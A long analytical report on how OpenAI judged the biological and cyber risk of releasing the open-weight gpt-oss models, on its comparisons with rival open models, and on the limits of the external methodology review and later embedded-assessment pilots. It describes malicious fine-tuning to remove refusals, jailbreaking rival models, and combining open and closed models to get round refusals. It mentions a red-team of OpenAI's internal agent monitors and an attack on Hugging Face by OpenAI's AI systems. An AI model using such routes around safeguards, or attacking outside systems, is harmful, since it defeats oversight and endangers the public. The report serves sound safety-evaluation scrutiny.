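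There are good reasons not to let fixed scores decide whether a model is High. Someone has to judge whether a test still works and how much its result matters. If OpenAI had promised in April to class any model as High if it beat the median expert on ProtocolQA, o3 would have qualified by a single point, because of a score that OpenAI later had to correct. OpenAI also replaced many of its hacking exercises between April and July. Models scored roughly 30–50% lower on the new set, so a threshold chosen for the old one would have been useless.

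This is a reason to use judgement, but not a reason to keep the thresholds secret. OpenAI could publish them and give its reasons whenever it departs from them. The framework allows OpenAI to withhold information for safety or to protect intellectual property. But publishing a threshold is unlikely to help anyone make a weapon, and OpenAI already publishes the scores and human baselines.

METR would prefer developers to publish defined thresholds and not revise them for each new model. It accepts that this is difficult when a developer adds new tests, so it suggests a compromise: the developer could update its thresholds regularly and show them to the public or outside reviewers before running the tests. OpenAI could then have kept its holistic process while reviewers checked whether it had changed its thresholds after seeing the results. Outsiders can't check this for gpt-oss and have to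 rely on OpenAI's word that it didn't.

### Why OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent differently

Less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology, without firm evidence that the model had reached that level. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT Agent without comprehensive mitigations, according to Fortune (2025).

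The two models' test results do not differ in an obvious way.

| Evidence | ChatGPT Agent | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Above the human average, but no higher than earlier models | Above the human average, below o3 |
| Tacit knowledge | Above the 80th-percentile expert, below the consensus | Above the 80th-percentile expert, below the consensus |
| ProtocolQA | Below both baselines, but above o3 | Below both baselines and below o3 |
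| SecureBio's assessment | About level with o3, and better when a task required many sources | About level with o3 on written tests, but less reliable and thorough overall |
| OpenAI's decision | Treat as High | Not High |

Like gpt-oss, ChatGPT Agent missed the ProtocolQA baselines, but OpenAI still treated it as High capability as a precaution. Missing those baselines was therefore not enough on its own to keep a model out of the High category.

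OpenAI explained that ChatGPT Agent was a small improvement on models that were already close to High. It reasoned that recent improvements might each look minor but could together take a model across the threshold. OpenAI also had evidence from SecureBio, whose staff had used the model and found that its ability to search and combine sources gave it some new capabilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor. On ten specialised biology questions that depended on searching the literature, ChatGPT Agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the sample favoured ChatGPT Agent.

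OpenAI also had seven biosecurity experts spend three to five hours each with a version that didn't refuse. The experts thought it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and the model made mistakes that could make even a semi-experienced person lose months of work. OpenAI described no comparable exercise for gpt-oss, although SecureBio's assessment included some manual testing by experts.

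OpenAI applied different standards of proof in these decisions. It can require convincing evidence that a model has reached High before treating it as High, or convincing evidence that it hasn't before treating it as below High. For a model near the threshold, the evidence may not be convincing either way, so the two standards can give different results. OpenAI applied the second standard to ChatGPT Agent. It has since written in the Frontier Governance Framework that, more generally, it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out.

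The best argument that the same precaution would not have made gpt-oss High is that OpenAI became cautious when a model improved on o3, and gpt-oss did not. Even after specialised training, gpt-oss was worse than o3 at debugging and, in SecureBio's assessment, less dependable. It also couldn't process images. OpenAI could therefore consistently treat ChatGPT Agent as High but not o3 or gpt-oss. Treating gpt-oss as High would have implied that o3, available since April, was High too.

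This argument makes the different decisions defensible, but it shows only that OpenAI ranked the models consistently, not that it set the High threshold in the right place. OpenAI was cautious about a model slightly more capable than o3 because it wasn't sure where High began, and that uncertainty also applies to models slightly less capable than o3. OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss on the browsing data from Deep Research, deliberately strengthening the ability that set ChatGPT Agent apart.

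If a model must clearly improve on o3 to be treated as High, gpt-oss is below High. The published results are not enough to place it there if a model is treated as High unless the evidence rules that out, because OpenAI has never shown what ruled out High for o3. Even so, the evidence suggests that gpt-oss was most likely below High in August 2025. But OpenAI had required stronger evidence than that when it assessed ChatGPT Agent, which, unlike gpt-oss, it could still monitor, restrict or withdraw after release.

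### Who made the decision

The SAG's published finding covers only the model's capability level. OpenAI does not report whether the group recommended releasing gpt-oss, and it presents the conclusion about other open models as its own. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release, but their paper does not make a final determination of the risk.

That decision belonged to Sam Altman or someone he designated. In the model card, OpenAI doesn't name the person who made it or disclose whether the SAG's members disagreed or asked for further tests, or whether the board's Safety and Security Committee reviewed the decision.

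In the framework, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results, its reasoning for a major deployment and any other decisive context. For gpt-oss, it published a good deal about the tests and results but much less about how the SAG weighed them. It published one sentence about the SAG's finding, which appears twice in the model card. The framework also requires OpenAI to document the SAG's decision and reasoning internally, and lets employees request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation.

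## The comparison with open models already available

Once the Safety Advisory Group had found fine-tuned gpt-oss below High capability, the framework required nothing more of OpenAI. The company also considered whether gpt-oss-120b would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, and concluded that it would not. Wallace and colleagues are a little less firm, writing that the release may add a small amount of new biological risk but does not significantly advance the frontier.

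OpenAI never defined "significantly", and its documents use different comparisons to answer the question. In the introduction to the model card, OpenAI compares the released versions of rival models with the fine-tuned gpt-oss, and reports that at least one rival comes close on most tests. Wallace and colleagues compare the same rivals with the released gpt-oss, without browsing. This standard is easier to meet because the released model mostly scored lower than the fine-tuned one.

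### Why OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight

The second question concerns marginal risk, an idea already well established in debates about open models. In early 2024, researchers including Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani argued that many warnings about open models described things people could already do with a search engine or a closed model, and that studies should measure what open models add. The NTIA made the same comparison in its report that July and recommended that the US government monitor open-weight models but not yet restrict them.

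Wallace and colleagues call the difference "differential harm", meaning the change in malicious capabilities relative to existing technologies. They gave it more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because OpenAI has no meaningful way to intervene after releasing weights. They don't explain the connection, but presumably it is that OpenAI can add protections to a hosted model, or withdraw it, if it helps attackers more than expected. OpenAI can't take back whatever gpt-oss adds to an attacker's options, so it matters a great deal whether it adds anything.

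Open weights can't be recalled after release, which also supports the argument. If DeepSeek's R1 already gives an attacker the same help as gpt-oss, withholding gpt-oss would not take that help away.

Closed models are also already available. Wallace and colleagues used o3 without refusals to approximate the most an attacker could get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. OpenAI can monitor and ban people who try this with o3, but nobody can do that to someone running R1 privately, so competing open models are the better baseline for an open release.

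In cybersecurity, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3 alone, and it published nothing on whether the release advanced the hacking ability of open models.

### How the models scored

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three open models: R1-0528, an update of DeepSeek's R1; Kimi K2 from Moonshot AI; and Qwen3 Thinking from Alibaba. The scores below are approximate because they come from an online summary of a chart by Wallace and colleagues. None of the three models had a browser, so the column headed "gpt-oss, similar conditions" gives scores for gpt-oss without a browser or extra biology training, the closest match. For the long-form questions, that column uses the version trained not to refuse.

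| Test | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Kimi K2 | Qwen3 Thinking | gpt-oss, similar conditions | gpt-oss, full biology version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | 74.4% | 66.6% | 76.8% | 62.5% | 71.5% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 68.7% | 74.6% | 67.8% | 68.0% | 75.7% |
| ProtocolQA | 23.8% | 15.4% | 22.1% | 26.5% | 28.2% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 18.4% | 18.3% | 16.7% | 23.0% | 25.7% |

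The knowledge tests support OpenAI's answer. On the long-form questions, R1 and Qwen3 scored higher than even the full biology version of gpt-oss, although Wallace and colleagues consider all these differences small enough to be noise. On tacit knowledge, Kimi K2 scored only about one point below the full version and well above gpt-oss under similar conditions.

gpt-oss did better than its rivals at debugging laboratory protocols. The full version led R1 by about four points on ProtocolQA, or roughly five of the 108 questions, which Wallace and colleagues describe as "slightly better". On TroubleshootingBench it led by about seven points, or four of the 52 questions. They report that this lead was statistically significant, and that the original gpt-oss was significantly ahead as well.

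A rival came close on "most" of these four tests only if a four-point gap on ProtocolQA counts as close. OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that gpt-oss scored highest on some biology tests, but adds that no open model consistently beat the others.

However, gpt-oss's largest improvement over earlier open models was in debugging, and weak debugging was OpenAI's most direct evidence that gpt-oss was below High. On TroubleshootingBench, the best rival scored 18 points below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 36.4%. The full version of gpt-oss closed about two-fifths of that gap, and gpt-oss tested under conditions similar to the rivals' closed about a quarter. The advance can reasonably be called small across all the tests, but it was not obviously small on TroubleshootingBench.

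### How two new models changed the comparison

At first, R1-0528 was the main open model compared with gpt-oss. It was also the only one in SecureBio's external assessment, which found fine-tuned gpt-oss generally ahead. On SecureBio's written tests, Wallace and colleagues put the average lead at three to five points, even when R1 had a browser.

That last figure is uncertain because OpenAI used Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial research tool that appears to run on R1, instead of building its own browsing version of R1. OpenAI cites doubts about R1's browsing setup as one reason it ran further comparisons itself.

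The other reason was that Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out in July 2025, after SecureBio had finished. OpenAI ran its own biology tests on both and concluded that they were competitive with fine-tuned gpt-oss. SecureBio's tests would have been a useful check on that conclusion, but Wallace and colleagues did not run them on the new models.

The scores in the table show that the newcomers closed the gap with fine-tuned gpt-oss only on tacit knowledge, where Kimi K2 raised the best rival score from about 69% to 75%. R1 was already ahead of fine-tuned gpt-oss on the long-form questions, and neither newcomer beat R1 on the two debugging tests. Without Kimi K2, fine-tuned gpt-oss would have led the open models by about seven points on tacit knowledge, in addition to its lead on both debugging tests.

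The answer to OpenAI's second question therefore depended partly on the release date. OpenAI had originally planned to publish its open model by the end of June, before either newcomer was available. The same gpt-oss would have looked like a larger advance then, although it would have been no more dangerous in itself. Marginal comparisons are supposed to work this way, but as a result, a delay of a few weeks can make an unchanged model look safer.

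### Whether the comparison was fair

OpenAI gave gpt-oss advantages that the other open models didn't have. It tested those models without fine-tuning and, in most tests, without browsing. When they refused the long-form questions, OpenAI used jailbreak prompts, which may produce worse answers than training a model not to refuse.

All of this probably lowered the rival models' scores relative to what an attacker could get from them. Wallace and colleagues say they are underestimating the rivals' worst-case capabilities. They did not have the capacity to fine-tune every model, and they argue that the differences in setup mostly favour gpt-oss. If a rival still beats gpt-oss, they can be more confident that the rival is more capable.

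This makes the comparison more likely to overstate than understate what gpt-oss adds. Qwen3, for example, had no browser or fine-tuning and still outscored the full biology version of gpt-oss on the long-form questions. Giving Qwen3 the same training would probably have widened its lead.

SecureBio's tests give some idea of how much browsing might have helped the rival models. In Wallace and colleagues' charts, R1 alone scored about 27% on World-Class Biology, the test of highly specialised topics, while Perplexity's R1-based tool scored about 43%. On human pathogens, the scores were about 44% and 51%. Perplexity may also have fine-tuned R1, so browsing might not explain the whole difference.

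The argument is weaker where gpt-oss outperformed the other open models. Some of its lead on TroubleshootingBench may come from OpenAI's extra training, but not all of it, because the released version also led without that training. To measure how much an attacker would gain by switching to gpt-oss, OpenAI would have to fine-tune the other models just as thoroughly. The comparison also assumes that such training would help those models about as much as it helped gpt-oss, which OpenAI did not test.

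Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to use. Wallace and colleagues say they did not account for how easy each model is to fine-tune and run, or how often it gives false answers. gpt-oss-120b fits on one data-centre processor, while R1, with 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, with about a trillion, need much more hardware. Two models with the same biology score are not equally useful to someone who can afford to run only one of them. OpenAI's comparison also left out gpt-oss-20b, which is more naturally compared with other small models.

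Poor reliability, however, may limit how useful gpt-oss is. In OpenAI's own tests, gpt-oss-120b gave false answers to 78% of the questions in SimpleQA without a browser. A commenter on *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model*, an online discussion of the release, argued that OpenAI had tuned gpt-oss heavily for benchmarks, and that it did worse than the largest Qwen models on unusual or private tests. If so, its biology scores may overstate its usefulness. A reply pointed out that other developers also tune their open models for benchmarks, so it is unclear how much this changes the ranking.

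### The framework's separate rule about rivals

The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. This provision is easy to confuse with OpenAI's second question. To use it, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the release, judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer.

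OpenAI did not invoke this provision for gpt-oss. It had concluded that gpt-oss was below High, so it had no High-level safeguards to relax. It also did not claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba had released a High model. The provision would also be difficult to use for an open release, because OpenAI would have to show that its own model was better protected than the rival's, even though anyone could remove the refusals from either one.

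The second question served a different purpose from the provision, which could excuse weaker protection for a dangerous model. Comparing gpt-oss with other open models was an additional check on a model that had already passed. It is unclear how much this check could have affected the decision to release, because OpenAI did not say what it would have done if gpt-oss had been below High but far ahead of every other open model. The framework would still have allowed the release in that case.

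### How small advances add up

Every release in a series can pass a marginal comparison even when the series ends with a dangerous model. In a hypothetical example, the best open model scores 42% on a biology test, and experts agree that a model becomes dangerous at 54%. Four developers then release models one after another, each scoring three points higher than the last, and the fourth reaches 54%.

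| Release | Score | Gain over the previous best | Distance from the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 42% | | 12 points |
| Developer A | 45% | 3 points | 9 points |
| Developer B | 48% | 3 points | 6 points |
| Developer C | 51% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Developer D | 54% | 3 points | 0 points |

Each developer can truthfully say that its model is only slightly better than one people can already download. If the test has a margin of error of several points, as some of OpenAI's do, each can add that the improvement may be noise. Yet together they have moved the best open model from well below the threshold to the threshold. Every release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so Developer D compares its model with a score of 51%, not 42%.

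Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They write that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of open releases could push the frontier to High or Critical capability even if no single release were a large improvement.

Checking absolute risk would stop Developer D, because its model reaches 54% regardless of what the others have released. OpenAI's definition of High works for this check because its baseline, the tools of 2021, stays fixed as open models improve. OpenAI checked both kinds of risk for gpt-oss, so the objection does not defeat its case for this release. But it means that the comparison with rivals could not have justified the release without the finding on High.

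An absolute check also has weaknesses. Developer C's model would pass at 51%, and an attacker might gain the last three points through better software or training. Outsiders can't tell how close the series has come to the threshold unless they know where it is, and OpenAI has kept most of its biology thresholds private. One company's check also doesn't bind the others. If Developer D has no such policy, it can publish its model anyway, and every later developer can point to that model as the new baseline.

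*Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model* accepts that OpenAI's tests fairly strongly indicate that gpt-oss offers little more biological help than other open models. But it argues that the overall level of risk matters more for avoiding a race to the bottom. It offers a personal guess, with no published calculation, that the release will cause about 2,000 additional deaths in expectation through bioterrorism, and says the number would be higher if OpenAI were the only developer releasing such models. It still tentatively supports the release, expecting it to save more lives in the longer term. The guess shows how a release can look less harmful simply because other companies release similar models.

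### Open models since August 2025

Open models have improved quickly since gpt-oss was released, though sometimes in small steps. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. It found that the model was the most capable from any Chinese developer, but only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1.

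Open models had improved greatly by April 2026. Digital Today reported that CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released that month, to perform at about the level of GPT-5 from August 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, was similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

OpenAI had treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology. About eight months after gpt-oss, anyone could download DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had roughly the same general ability as GPT-5. This doesn't show that DeepSeek V4 Pro was High in biology, because CAISI compared the models' general ability, and a model can be good at mathematics and coding without being equally good at virology. But it was no longer a remote possibility that open models would reach High through a series of ordinary releases.

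There is less direct evidence about open models in biology. CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more of the questions than the American models did. It also scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, compared with the 80.1% OpenAI had reported for gpt-oss-120b. Only some of the GPQA Diamond questions concern biology.

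Closed models have improved greatly in biology, which suggests what open models may soon be able to do. In April 2026, SecureBio tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that they beat all its human expert scores on written tests of biology and biosecurity knowledge. The models also did well on longer agentic tasks, but those results were less conclusive.

The evidence in cybersecurity is much better. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared open models with earlier closed ones. In mid-2026 the best open models were four to seven months behind. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, as gpt-oss was. AISI cautions against applying these figures to other fields, so we can't use them to estimate the gap in biology.

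AISI also tested models on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic that was less than seven months older. A long attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, but an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, low enough that an attacker could afford many failures.

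A month after GLM-5.2, Moonshot announced Kimi K3. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the model started with access to it, but UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself. It was still far behind the best closed models at writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a software flaw. In tests on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

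In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of OpenAI's simulated networks unaided. Kimi K3 was tested on different networks, so the results are not directly comparable. Moonshot has since published Kimi K3's weights, according to TechInformed, so a developer who now asks only whether a new model adds to what people can already download would be comparing it with Kimi K3.

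## The external review by METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang

OpenAI designed the simulated attack on gpt-oss, carried it out, set the thresholds and judged the results. The main outside check on the method came from METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who has co-written several papers on AI agents that exploit software flaws. They improved the experiment but did not repeat it, and OpenAI did not ask METR whether to release the model.

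### What the reviewers saw

The reviewers worked mainly from documents. OpenAI gave them an early draft of the paper by Wallace and colleagues, unpublished details of the fine-tuning data, and information about the method and the software the model used during tests. They could then question the paper's authors for an hour. METR says the reviewers also received transcripts of what a model did on each task.

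OpenAI first tried malicious fine-tuning on o4-mini, its closed model of similar general ability to gpt-oss. The draft's results and the transcripts that the reviewers saw came from that trial. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b afterwards, so it could still change the training data and the tests in response to their comments. But METR lists no gpt-oss transcripts among its materials. Those transcripts would have helped a reviewer tell whether the model failed a task because it lacked the knowledge or because its training had gone badly. METR judged OpenAI's follow-up from the company's explanations and the published paper.

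The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI belongs to, calls this kind of work a methodology review. The reviewer examines how a developer tests a model but doesn't test the model itself.

SecureBio commented on the method and also tested a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had already fine-tuned. Those tests are evidence about what one altered model could do in biology, but they can't show whether a better-designed attack would have produced a more dangerous model, which was the subject of the methodology review. Wallace and colleagues write that SecureBio and OpenAI ran the automated tests together, so SecureBio's testing was not entirely separate from OpenAI's. OpenAI describes no similar outside testing of the cybersecurity version.

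### What the reviewers could recommend

OpenAI told the reviewers it would consider only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and either drew out more of the model's dangerous abilities or added tests. OpenAI also had to be able to carry out each recommendation within 14 business days, using data it could obtain.

A company preparing a release needs advice it can act on, but the time limit probably ruled out some of the most informative experiments. OpenAI could hardly have studied novices over weeks of laboratory work in that time. Retraining gpt-oss on large amounts of biology text, or fine-tuning DeepSeek R1 as thoroughly as gpt-oss, might also have taken too long. These experiments would have addressed three of the largest uncertainties in OpenAI's case.

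OpenAI had also invited ideas for safeguards in an earlier version of the guidelines, but it dropped that category. METR still suggested one safeguard as a low priority. According to METR, OpenAI did not adopt it.

METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or the merits of releasing its weights. On the capability thresholds, OpenAI asked METR only whether the reasons were clear, not whether they were valid. METR could therefore have been satisfied with every part of the fine-tuning method without having a view on whether a model below the thresholds was safe to release.

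A nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its post to OpenAI for review and approval. OpenAI had METR remove a passage comparing the published paper with an earlier draft. The passage concerned the request for clear criteria for High, the one urgent recommendation that METR considers only partly addressed. Without the comparison, readers have to rely on METR's summary of what OpenAI changed in response.

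### How many recommendations OpenAI adopted

OpenAI reports that the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11. The reviewers labelled 12 of the 22 as high urgency, and OpenAI acted on 9 of those. METR, which submitted 17 recommendations, gives somewhat different figures.

| Count | Recommendations | Acted on | High urgency | High urgency, acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for all reviewers | 22 | 11 | 12 | 9 |
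| OpenAI, for METR's alone (as METR reports it) | 17 | 9 | 6 | Not stated |
| METR, for its own | 17 | 8 | 6 | 5, and one in part |

Most of the difference comes from counting different sets of recommendations. The rest, 9 versus 8 of METR's 17, is probably due to the recommendation on criteria for High, which OpenAI lists as implemented and METR counts as partly addressed.

Subtracting METR's figures from OpenAI's leaves SecureBio and Kang with only five of the 22 recommendations but six of the 12 urgent ones. Overlapping recommendations could explain this mismatch. All the totals would agree if SecureBio and Kang added five urgent recommendations of their own, one of the two reviewers also gave a high rating to a recommendation METR had rated lower, and OpenAI acted on METR's six urgent recommendations, the shared one, and two of the other five. This is only a reconstruction, because OpenAI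 did not publish a list of who recommended what.

OpenAI acted on three-quarters of the urgent recommendations but only two of the other ten. In the model card, it gives reasons for declining three urgent recommendations but doesn't describe the eight less urgent ones it also left out. Many of these were probably extra tests, since METR recommended six additional evaluations or benchmarks and counts two as implemented.

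The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which judged gpt-oss to be below High, also received METR's recommendations to OpenAI.

### METR's six urgent recommendations

In two of its urgent recommendations, METR asked OpenAI to check that ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, was sound. OpenAI corrected the test, reran the models and confirmed that gpt-oss never refused the questions. It also lists the new TroubleshootingBench test among its responses.

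METR also wanted OpenAI to fine-tune gpt-oss on tasks more like those in ProtocolQA. OpenAI added the training set of real protocols with errors inserted by o3.

These changes made the evidence on debugging considerably stronger. The extra training made it less likely that gpt-oss scored low only because OpenAI had never taught it the task, and the new test meant the result no longer depended on a single set of questions with a history of problems. gpt-oss still scored below the experts after both changes. The changes could also have made the release harder to justify, because a large improvement after training would have undermined OpenAI's clearest evidence that gpt-oss was below High.

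METR's other urgent requests were mostly for information that readers would need in order to interpret the results:

- **More attempts per question:** METR asked for graphs showing how biology and cybersecurity scores change as a model gets more tries. It credits OpenAI with one such graph, for the tacit knowledge test. Wallace and colleagues also plot the hacking exercises this way, so OpenAI did cover both subjects, but it published no such graph for either test of protocol debugging.
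- **The attacker's resources:** METR asked what OpenAI assumed about the computing power, expertise and data of "low-resource actors". OpenAI added a description of an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget. That is a small budget for a leading AI company but a large one for most criminals, and OpenAI did not estimate what someone with a few thousand dollars could do.
- **Refusals:** METR wanted to know which failures came from refusing and which from lack of ability. OpenAI published separate results for the version trained only to comply, which let readers tell the two apart.
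- **Criteria for High:** OpenAI explained why it used ProtocolQA but did not publish the scores at which it would consider a model High.

METR's word "implemented" means that OpenAI did roughly what METR had asked. It doesn't mean that METR considered the result sufficient.

In response to the reviewers as a group, OpenAI also replaced an outdated virology test with the latest, 322-question version, and explained more fully who its human experts were and how it had calculated their scores. It had its own researchers, rather than outsiders, check that the fine-tuning used the best available settings, which helps show whether the attack was as strong as it could have been.

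### The urgent recommendations OpenAI declined

METR considers all six of its urgent recommendations at least partly addressed, so the three that OpenAI declined probably came from SecureBio or Kang.

One suggestion was to use best-of-N sampling in every test, where a model produces several answers or next steps and then it or another model chooses the best. OpenAI replied that it had already done some experiments like this and expected little from repeating all the tests. A version of the method produced small gains in cybersecurity, which gives that some support, but it might work differently in biology. The method suits open-ended debugging questions, because a model might recognise a good diagnosis among several even if it doesn't produce one every time. Wallace and colleagues themselves list best-of-N with a model as judge among the techniques that could improve performance. OpenAI's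 prediction may well have been right, but an attacker could use the method cheaply and without training the model, so it was worth trying on at least the two debugging tests.

Another recommendation was to remove ProtocolQA from the thresholds. OpenAI kept the test for the information it added, and said that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release. METR had instead asked OpenAI to justify using ProtocolQA and to make it more reliable.

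The third recommendation OpenAI declined concerned people who use open and closed models together. Someone could ask a closed model for help with most of a project and turn to gpt-oss only for the parts the closed model refuses. gpt-oss might then be useful to an attacker even if it were worse than the closed model at everything, because it would answer the requests the closed model refused. The reviewer wanted OpenAI to estimate this by scoring a closed model's refusals as zero, then calculating a combined score with another model's answers in place of the refusals.

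OpenAI objected that the calculation would reveal little, because closed models rarely refuse the harmless questions in most of its biology tests, leaving few gaps for gpt-oss to fill. This is a good reason not to run the calculation on those tests, but it means that the tests were poorly suited to measuring the risk, not that the risk is small. OpenAI could have made the comparison on the exception its reply mentions, apparently the long-form questions written with Gryphon Scientific, which models do refuse.

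OpenAI's researchers already knew of the risk, since Wallace and colleagues cite *Adversaries can misuse combinations of safe models*, a 2024 paper by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt. OpenAI's tests of o3 without refusals give a rough upper limit for attacks on o3 alone, but they don't show how much easier an attack becomes when a freely available model will answer whatever o3 won't.

### Whether the reviewers validated the method

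In the model card, OpenAI writes that it engaged the three reviewers to "independently review and validate" its fine-tuning method. METR describes its part more modestly, saying that it reviewed the methodology and made recommendations. In a progress report that November, METR (2025) called the work "input" to OpenAI's risk assessment.

OpenAI's phrase describes what it engaged the reviewers to do. It does not state that they approved the method, though a reader could easily take it that way. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025), published the same month as METR's progress report, defined third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm claims about safety or provide additional evidence for them. The gpt-oss methodology review is better described as providing additional evidence than as confirming OpenAI's claims.

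METR concluded that OpenAI had at least partly addressed its six most urgent requests, but expressed no view on whether fine-tuned gpt-oss was below High. METR did not fine-tune gpt-oss with its own data and techniques to check whether it got a more capable model, or examine OpenAI's training run for signs that the model was still improving when training stopped. Either check would have been a stronger test of OpenAI's method.

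The reviewers' independence also had limits. OpenAI chose them, selected the material they saw, decided which recommendations were in scope and approved METR's account. SecureBio had also supplied one of the biology tests OpenAI was using. None of this suggests that the reviewers held back. METR publicly criticised OpenAI for keeping its thresholds private, and readers know about the missing criteria and the removed passage because METR wrote about them.

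The review is good evidence that OpenAI took the simulated attack seriously and corrected some weaknesses in it. It is much weaker evidence that gpt-oss was below the High threshold, though it does make the debugging results more trustworthy.

### What outside assessors can see now

OpenAI has since given some outside assessors much more access. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it again worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. But this time METR could run the model, including a "railfree" version, and read its raw chain of thought.

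The following month, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, began a three-week test of the system OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour by its internal AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) says the two testers had access to OpenAI's internal code and documents and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found several new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report.

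In September 2026, after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's AI systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced a pilot programme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI says that, depending on the assessment, the evaluators may receive access including source code, training data, monitoring systems, checkpoints saved during training, and conversations with the staff responsible (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

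| | gpt-oss methodology review, 2025 | Embedded pilots, announced November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with OpenAI | A one-hour question session | Six weeks on site for Transluce, four months for a team of six from Apollo Research |
| Material | A draft paper, details of the data and method, and o4-mini transcripts | Selected internal models and records, which differ between assessors |
| Experiments by the reviewers | None | Yes, within an agreed scope |
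| Publication | OpenAI approved METR's post | OpenAI can request redactions, and assessors can explain how these affect their conclusions |
| Subject | Malicious fine-tuning of an open-weight model | Mainly alignment and safeguards during training and internal use |

The assessors still work under substantial restrictions. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. However, it accepts no payment from OpenAI, and it will report which requests OpenAI declined and give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee. METR's post on gpt-oss mentions no similar way of reporting to the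 board.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. If METR had worked on these terms in 2025, OpenAI might still have had the passage about the earlier draft removed, since it considers drafts confidential. METR did tell readers what was missing, but in a post that needed OpenAI's approval.

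Critics say the pilots fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) had reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a firm conclusion.

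Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedding assessors in AI companies because testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late. By then, an AI system may already have caused harm inside the company. This argument applies somewhat less to gpt-oss, because most of the danger would begin when people downloaded it, so testing the near-final model was reasonable. For a closer review, the reviewers needed access to that model, to the fine-tuning run and to the thresholds the SAG used.

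Outside assessors would also need to finish earlier for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. OpenAI can use that time to add protections to a hosted model even after launch, but it would need the findings early enough to fix an open-weight model before anyone could download the weights.

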